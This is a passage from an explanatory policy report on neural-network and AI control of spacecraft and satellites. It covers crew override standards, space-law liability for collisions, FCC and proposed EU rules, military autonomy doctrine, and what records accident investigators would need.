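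Fault detection is difficult with a network because the network produces a command even for inputs it has no sensible answer to. Conventional software can also misidentify faults. During one manoeuvre, the ISS's thrusters reacted to the station's own flexing and made it shake harder. The Russian software then wrongly flagged two healthy thrusters as failed. A network trained on a simulated station that cannot bend might make the same kind of mistake, so its training and tests should include a flexible one.

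The standard requires manual steering to give the crew real control, and it explicitly rejects a design in which they can only choose between options from the automatic guidance. An AI that offered three possible manoeuvres and accepted no others would not comply.

The override rule has an exception for cases where switching to manual control would itself cause a catastrophe. Designers of a learned system should avoid relying on this exception. If a network flew a craft toward a station too fast for a person to brake in time, the crew could not safely use the override. Runtime assurance could prevent this by keeping the craft within speeds and distances at which a person can still take over.

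The standard also requires a system to survive at least one accidental action by an operator, even after another part has failed. It defines an operator as a human, so a wrong command from an AI agent would presumably count as hazardous software behaviour, and the crew would need a way to stop its effects.

When a craft arrives without a crew, the people on the station must at least be able to tell it to stop, continue or back away. The standard counts docking, up to the opening of the hatch, as part of this phase. Nauka had not got past that point, and the station's crew had no way to command it to stop from inside the station.

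The crew should be able to isolate a malfunctioning module after docking as well, by cutting off its thrusters, data connection and ventilation separately. A single switch would be simpler, but it might also cut off something the crew needs, such as the oxygen that Nauka can produce. A station should therefore be able to keep its crew alive for some time without any one module.

These rules apply to NASA's own missions. The Space Review explains that NASA wants similar certification for its astronauts on commercial stations, because it does not consider informed consent, which private space travellers give, enough for its employees. The law on private crews is much less complete.

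### Autonomy far from Earth

NASA's standard defines a system as autonomous if it can work without Earth, and automated if it works without a human. An astronaut who closes a valve by hand on the way to Mars is acting autonomously, but without automation.

Signal delay is a strong argument for autonomy in this sense. A crew at Mars would wait about 6 to 44 minutes for an answer from Earth. In a ship of 300 cubic metres, a three-centimetre hole would lower the pressure to 70 kilopascals in about 16 minutes, so the crew could not count on a reply in time. NASA already requires crewed craft to keep people alive without contact with Earth. But trained people and reliable rules matter more than AI in an emergency this simple.

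Learned systems could be more useful for slow, complicated faults. A crew of four cannot know everything the specialists in a control centre know. If the carbon dioxide remover gradually lost capacity, an AI could search the manuals and years of telemetry for a cause. The crew would have days to test its suggestion, and specialists on Earth could check it within an hour or so. In *AI is not ready to fly solo in space*, Tremper (2026) considers AI not yet intelligent enough to keep travellers safe on its own.

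Crews that rely on such a system lose skills they rarely use. *Collision in Space* argues that astronauts can override automation properly only if they understand it and keep training during the flight. Tsibliev's last simulator session was four months before the Mir collision, and a journey to Mars would normally take longer than that. A ship bound for Mars should therefore carry a simulator for docking, leaks and loss of attitude control. Practising on the real system is riskier, since the collision happened during a test of the manual backup.

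Misplaced trust is harder to train away. After months of good advice from an AI, a crew may stop checking it, just as operators may approve an agent's commands out of habit. Simulator exercises could include deliberately wrong advice, perhaps once a month, so that the crew keeps checking. Too many planted errors might teach them to ignore good advice as well, so trials on Earth would have to determine the right number.

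The crew may also be unavailable or incapacitated, and NASA's software handbook calls for critical functions to keep running in that case. One compromise is for the software to announce its planned action, wait as long as is safe, and act unless somebody objects. In a 900-cubic-metre station with a three-centimetre hole, it might wait ten minutes before closing a ventilation valve, but with a ten-centimetre hole it should close the valve at once and let the crew reopen it.

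## Licensing, liability and accident investigation

International space law holds states responsible for satellites, including those of private companies. Its main treaties date from 1967 and 1972, long before satellites carried neural networks, and contain no rules on AI. They still apply to AI-controlled satellites because they assign responsibility based on a state's connection to a satellite, regardless of how it is controlled.

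### Which state answers for a satellite

Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes a state responsible for its companies' activities in space as well as its own, and requires it to authorise and continuously supervise what those companies do. The duty to supervise therefore continues after the launch licence ends, and still applies if a company replaces a satellite's written control law with a neural network while the satellite is in orbit. AstroForge's planned Autonomy-1 will be hard to supervise because it will take no commands. Once it has separated from its rocket, the United States will be able to observe it but not to make anyone correct it.

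Article VII of the Outer Space Treaty makes the launching state liable for damage. A launching state is one that launches an object, pays for the launch, or provides the territory or facility for it. One satellite can have several launching states, and a state that suffers damage can claim the full amount from any of them.

The Liability Convention of 1972 sets two standards. If a satellite harms people or property on the ground, or an aircraft in flight, the launching state must pay even if nobody was at fault. If it damages another state's spacecraft in orbit, the launching state pays only if the damage was its fault or the fault of people it is responsible for. The usual justification is that spacecraft operators have accepted the risks of space and people on the ground have not. But the fault standard also covers people on board a spacecraft, so if a satellite killed the crew of another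 country's station, that country would have to prove fault to be compensated.

States have rarely used these rules. In 1978 the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954 scattered radioactive debris over Canada, which claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars and received 3 million in 1981. After Iridium 33 and Cosmos 2251 collided in 2009, neither the United States nor Russia publicly filed a claim. No tribunal has decided what counts as fault in orbit.

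The Convention defines damage as death, injury, or loss of or damage to property. On most readings, that excludes the cost of a lost signal. If a faulty AI shut down an internet constellation without breaking anything, customers would have to rely on their contracts and national law.

### A collision caused by a neural network

Suppose a company in state A operates an imaging satellite whose neural network can fire the thrusters. The network makes an unannounced burn, and the satellite hits and destroys a $300 million satellite from state B. State B must show that A is a launching state, that the burn caused the collision, and that somebody was at fault. Because a network is not a person, B has to find a human failure, such as a skipped test or an ignored alarm.

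The Convention doesn't define fault. A claims commission would probably compare the company's conduct with its licence, technical standards and the practice of careful operators. The table gives a judgement of how strong B's case would be on different facts.

| What the evidence shows | Case for fault |
|---|---|
| The company retrained the network and did not repeat the tests | Strong |
| A watchdog warned of trouble for several minutes, and the company had arranged for nobody to respond | Strong |
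| The company published no ephemeris, so B's satellite could not avoid the burn | Strong if the burn was planned, weaker if it came without warning |
| The company tested thoroughly and fitted a guardrail, but a combination of inputs that nobody had foreseen defeated both | Weak |
| B's own satellite had changed course without notice shortly before | Weak, or shared fault |

A formula from American negligence law makes the comparison more precise. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, Judge Learned Hand proposed that a person is negligent if

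B < P × L,

where B is the cost of a precaution, P the probability of the harm it would prevent and L the size of that harm. Suppose more realistic tests would have cost $200,000 and reduced the chance of this collision by 1 in 1,000. P × L is then $300,000, so skipping the tests was negligent. Harm from fragments to other operators would make L larger still. No international tribunal has to use this formula, and P would be hard to establish. A few dozen clean trials can't distinguish a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 100,000.

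State B would also struggle to obtain the evidence. Radar could show that A's satellite changed course, but not why. The telemetry, the network's parameters and the test records would belong to the company. Under the Convention, states present claims through diplomatic channels, normally within a year of the damage. If the two states can't agree within another year, either can call for a three-member commission. The commission's decision is binding only if both states have agreed to be bound by it, and the Convention gives the commission no power to seize a company's files.

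This favours operators who keep poor records. States could correct it by agreeing to presume fault whenever an operator cannot produce the inputs and outputs of its control software for the hours before a collision. An operator with good records could still show that it had been careful. Armed forces would probably refuse to hand over such data, so states might have to let a trusted third party examine the data in private.

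### What American licences demand

American agencies split the licensing of satellites by activity. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses launches and re-entries, the Commerce Department licenses private satellites that photograph the Earth, and the FCC licenses the use of radio. Nearly every satellite needs a radio, so the FCC has become the main regulator of debris.

Under rules the FCC adopted in 2020 and 2022, an applicant for a low-orbit satellite must show that the satellite has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting a large object during its time in orbit. Disposal must have at least a 90 per cent chance of success, with a goal of 99 per cent for large constellations, and the satellite must leave low orbit within five years of the end of its mission. The applicant must also promise to assess every collision warning and reduce the risk if necessary. The FCC proposed a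 complete rewrite of its satellite rules in October 2025, so these details may change.

None of these requirements depends on whether a person, a written rule or a neural network steers the satellite. Because they regulate results, they don't become outdated when the technology changes. But in the collision calculation, an applicant may count the risk as zero for any period in which the satellite effectively avoids large objects. This assumption is reasonable for one satellite, but for thousands that run the same software, it leaves out the case in which they all stop avoiding objects together. The FCC could close this gap by asking large operators how soon their satellites would begin to collide if control were lost, and how quickly the operators could restore it.

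The Commerce Department's traffic service, TraCSS, can warn operators but can't order a satellite to move, so it doesn't fill the gap either. It was still unfinished in August 2026.

Some activities in orbit have no clear regulator. The FAA reviews what a rocket carries before launch, but it does not supervise a repair craft or a private station afterwards. In an August 2025 executive order, the president told the Commerce Department to propose a way to authorise such missions. Congress has also barred the FAA until January 2028 from most regulation meant to protect people aboard commercial spacecraft during launch and re-entry, though companies must inform them of the risks in writing. NASA's human-rating requirements don't apply to private crews.

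American law also requires launch companies to insure against harm to third parties, but it has no general insurance requirement for satellites already in orbit. The United States could therefore owe another country compensation for a collision and be unable to recover the money from a bankrupt satellite operator.

### The proposed EU Space Act

The European Commission proposed a common space law, the *EU Space Act* (2025), in June 2025. It would limit debris, require operators to use collision-avoidance services and share their satellites' positions, and set cybersecurity rules.

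The EU Space Act was still a proposal in December 2026. The Brussels Times' *MEPs back EU ‘Space Act’ as orbital congestion doubles in three years* reports that the European Parliament's industry committee adopted its position in November by 72 votes to one, with two abstentions, and backed negotiations with the member states. Andrius Kubilius, the EU commissioner for space, had hoped for agreement in the second half of the year, according to Agence Europe's *Member states note progress on space act*. He discussed the proposal with an Italian minister on 3 December. The Italian account of the meeting, summarised in LSDI's *EU Space Act, Urso incontra Kubilius*, mentions no agreement, final text or approval date.

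The most detailed version of the safety rules is a compromise text issued in March 2026 by the Cypriot presidency of the Council, which represents the member states. E+H's *Sustainability in Orbit*, a commentary for operators, explains the main duties. A spacecraft whose orbit rises above 400 kilometres would have to be able to manoeuvre. Its operator would have to send ephemerides and their uncertainties to a free EU collision-avoidance service soon after the satellite reaches orbit, and be able to produce daily forecasts that include planned manoeuvres. Constellations of ten or more satellites would have extra duties, and those of 100 or more would have stricter ones.

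The text also contains a procedure for two manoeuvrable satellites on a collision course. The manoeuvre must give the greatest weight to protecting crewed craft, reduce the risk to a tenth or less of the level that triggers a manoeuvre, and create no unreasonable new risks. If both satellites are registered with the EU service, their operators first try to agree. If they can't, the service recommends a solution based on a common standard, which could take account of crews, age, manoeuvring ability and the importance of each mission.

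E+H compares this to a right-of-way rule and the service to an air traffic controller. The second comparison goes a little too far, because a controller can instruct a pilot, while the service would only recommend a manoeuvre. A standard written as precise rules could still help automatic satellites. If both satellites' software applied it to the same data, one would move and the other would hold its course, so their manoeuvres could not cancel out. But nobody has written the standard yet. The procedure also gives the operators a "reasonable" time to agree, and a conjunction that appears only five hours ahead may leave little time for that. If an operator is not registered, the service can only try to contact it.

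None of the duties that E+H describes depends on what kind of software controls the satellite. Operators would have to report a loss of manoeuvrability or an unusual operation that affects the orbit, but the listed events do not include a switch from a written control law to a neural network. That switch would be simple to add to the list, at least for software that can fire thrusters or suppress an avoidance manoeuvre.

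Two proposals to speed up approval could each leave serious risks unexamined. The draft text from the Council of the European Union (2026) would allow a single certificate for a whole constellation. This makes sense for nearly identical satellites, but only if examiners also consider what happens when all of them fail together. The Parliament's committee wants some applications to count as approved if the authority misses its deadline, subject to exceptions, according to WH Partners' *One Small Step For The EU Space Act* (2026). An authority is most likely to miss a deadline when a design is unfamiliar, so learned control of thrusters should be one of the exceptions.

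Under the proposal, the country that certifies a satellite's safety may also not be the one liable for damage it causes. The country where the operator has its main base would certify the satellite, and other member states would have to accept the result. But a country that provided the launch site remains a launching state, so it could have to pay for a collision by a satellite it had no right to check against its own safety standards. The Council of the European Union's *Regulation on the safety, resilience and sustainability of space activities* (2026), a progress report from May, reports that member states want clarity about their liability under both space treaties. All of them still had reservations about the proposal's text.

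Another dispute concerns the many satellites that serve both civilian and military customers. Kubilius argues that they pose the same collision danger as any others and so need the same technical rules. He is right about the physics, but de Selding, in *EU Council, as expected, sends proposed EU Space Act back*, reports that countries' control over their own military systems was still unresolved in May. The treatment of foreign companies is also unsettled, and The Journal of Space Commerce's *EU Space Act Faces Legal Questions, U.S. Pushback* (2026) describes a formal objection from the US government.

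The draft law would exempt objects launched before a date that negotiators have not yet set. Starlink satellites last about five years, so replacements launched after that date would gradually bring the fleet under the law. Longer-lived satellites in higher orbits could remain exempt for decades.

### Does the EU AI Act cover satellite control?

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places its strictest ordinary duties on "high-risk" systems. Their providers must manage risks, test for accuracy and robustness, keep logs and make human oversight possible. One high-risk category covers AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or supplies of water, gas, heating or electricity, but it does not list space.

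Satellite control could still fall under digital infrastructure. The AI Act explains that term by referring to the digital section of the EU law on the resilience of critical services. That section includes public communications networks, while ground infrastructure for other space services has its own section. A constellation that provides internet access could therefore qualify, but a fleet of imaging satellites probably would not.

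The Act is also unclear about what counts as a "safety component". Its definition includes components whose failure endangers people or property, which fits a neural network that steers a satellite. But its explanatory text describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that protect the infrastructure and are not needed for it to function. A satellite can't function without attitude control, so on that reading a learned controller would not be high-risk, although a learned watchdog monitoring it would be. Regulators could resolve this with guidance.

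These duties do not apply yet, because an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the category that includes critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and those developed only for scientific research. The research exemption probably covers experiments like the Würzburg flight. A system that serves both military and civilian customers would not qualify for the military exemption.

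### Who decides in a military emergency

Military satellites mostly fall outside these civilian rules, although their governments remain responsible for them under the space treaties. The Space Review argues that the US Space Force should define in its doctrine which decisions an autonomous spacecraft may take. The service's main doctrine document, from April 2025, describes orbital and electronic warfare but does not define these decisions.

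The article proposes three steps. The doctrine should set thresholds beyond which a spacecraft may decide for itself, and name who is responsible if it decides wrongly. Engineers should then design those limits into new spacecraft, partly as hardware locks. Finally, each spacecraft should record the decisions it makes while out of contact so that commanders can examine them later.

Jamming is the best argument for giving a spacecraft some autonomy. Commanders can't send orders if an opponent has cut the link, so a satellite that must wait for permission would be defenceless when an attack is most likely. The article also warns that autonomous refuelling and manoeuvring could enter service by 2027, and that adding limits to expensive spacecraft afterwards would be difficult.

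An opponent can exploit a fixed threshold if they know it. If a satellite always moves away when another craft comes within 20 kilometres, the opponent can make it waste propellant by repeatedly approaching to 19 kilometres. The Space Force could publish the principles behind its thresholds and keep the numbers secret. Another drawback is that if a limit is locked in hardware, nobody can correct it after launch.

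The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons covers part of the problem. It requires commanders and operators to be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This doesn't require a person to approve each action, and an evasive burn is not normally a use of force. Doctrine is therefore most needed for actions that use no weapon but could look hostile, such as a close approach to another country's satellite. The Space Review asks who is responsible if such an approach starts a diplomatic crisis. The United States is responsible to other countries whatever its doctrine says, so doctrine can only decide who is responsible within the chain of command.

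### Who has to disclose what

SpaceX files its half-yearly reports because it offered to, and the FCC wrote the offer into SpaceX's 2021 and 2022 licences. The FCC asks how many conjunctions Starlink had, how many led to a manoeuvre or to contact with another operator, and what difficulties arose. SpaceX also lists the satellites it has taken out of service and says whether it is still in contact with each one.

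SpaceX complains that few other operators have to file such reports. It wants the FCC to require them from everyone, including companies that license their satellites abroad but sell services in the United States. It argues that when only one operator publishes its problems, the public may wrongly conclude that this operator is the most dangerous. It also asks regulators to check the quality of the position data that operators share. Many operators publish none, some publish only before a planned manoeuvre, and others don't keep their contact details up to date. SpaceX singles out Chinese and Russian operators, but an FCC rule would apply to them only if they wanted access to the American market.

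The argument is sound, even though the company has a commercial interest in burdening its competitors. Nobody can compare the safety of two fleets if only one reports. A small fleet can also have a large effect on others. Four Satellogic imaging satellites accounted for 5,192 Starlink manoeuvres in six months, though this may be only because they share Starlink's altitudes, rather than because anyone flew them badly.

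The most obvious objection to wider duties is the extra work. If each half-yearly report took 40 hours to write, that would be about 26 seconds a year for each active Starlink satellite, but two working weeks a year for a university with a single satellite. The Parliament's committee shares this concern and wants lighter requirements for small and medium-sized companies under the EU law. But a small operator could skip the routine statistics and still report every loss of control and every unplanned burn, in a report that would fit on one page in most years.

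Secrecy is a harder problem, because a list of manoeuvres can reveal what a military customer is photographing, and a detailed account of a software fault can help an attacker. Operators could delay these details or give them only to the regulator. They can't withhold a satellite's position this way, because other operators need it within hours to avoid a collision.

### What an investigation would need

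International rules set out in advance who investigates an airliner crash. The country where the accident happened leads the investigation, and the countries that registered, operated, designed and built the aircraft can take part. The purpose is to prevent another accident, not to assign blame. In the United States, the independent National Transportation Safety Board investigates. Its conclusions can't be used as evidence in claims for damages, but the facts it collects can.

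Spaceflight has no such system for accidents in orbit. The FAA's accident rules cover launches and re-entries, and the company usually leads the investigation under FAA oversight. After a failure in orbit, the owner decides what to publish. JAXA explained Hitomi's failure in detail, NASA released only a summary of its DART report, and SpaceX has described the cause of its July 2025 outage in a few sentences. The proposed EU law would let authorities demand information, and in some cases inspect premises and impose fines, but the draft describes these powers as ways to find infringements. Companies may be less open with an investigator who can fine them.

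Orbit also belongs to no country, so it isn't obvious who should lead an investigation. When an aircraft crashes outside any country's territory, the country that registered it investigates. If satellites from two countries collided, that rule would point to both countries, and each might owe the other compensation. They could agree beforehand on a neutral agency to investigate, with access to both operators' records.

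An investigator of a learned controller would need several kinds of record:

- the inputs to the network, its commands and the resulting motion, all with accurate times
- every change that a guardrail or a person made to those commands
- the exact versions of the network, the surrounding software and the guardrail's limits
- the simulator, reward formula and test results from training
- all commands and files sent from the ground.

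With an exact copy of the satellite's network, the investigator can replay the recorded inputs. If the copy gives the same bad command, the fault lay in the network or its inputs. If it gives a different one, something such as a radiation strike may have changed the network on board. The satellite should also send regular checksums of its stored network so that investigators can check for such changes.

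An AI agent's decisions are harder to reconstruct. Language models often choose their words partly at random, so a second run may give a different answer. The supplier may also have withdrawn the version of the model that was in use. The operator would need to keep the agent's complete log and ideally a fixed copy of the model.

A satellite's memory is likely to be lost in a collision, unlike an aircraft's flight recorder, which is built to survive a crash. The satellite therefore has to transmit its records beforehand. A controller like Würzburg's, with 39 inputs and three outputs per second, produces about 14.5 megabytes of data a day at 32 bits per number. A radio link of one megabit per second can send this in two minutes. A small satellite with a link of 9,600 bits per second would need more than three hours, far longer than its daily contact. It could instead send the last ten minutes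 of data at the start of each pass, which takes 84 seconds, and send the rest only if something unusual had happened. This would miss a failure that began and ended between passes, unless the satellite could relay its data through another one.

Near misses are more common than accidents, so operators could learn more from them. NASA has run a confidential reporting system for American aviation since 1976. A pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty, and NASA removes names before it shares the report. Pilots have less reason to stay silent because the reports go to NASA rather than the FAA, which enforces the rules.

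Satellite operators could report guardrail interventions, watchdog alarms and cases where shadow software disagreed with the software in control. Suppose a fault in a widely used network appears once in 500 years of satellite operation. An operator with ten satellites would see it about once in 50 years, while a hundred such operators sharing reports would see it twice a year. The Parliament's committee has proposed an EU network for sharing information on threats and good practice, which could also take these reports if companies trusted it to keep them confidential.
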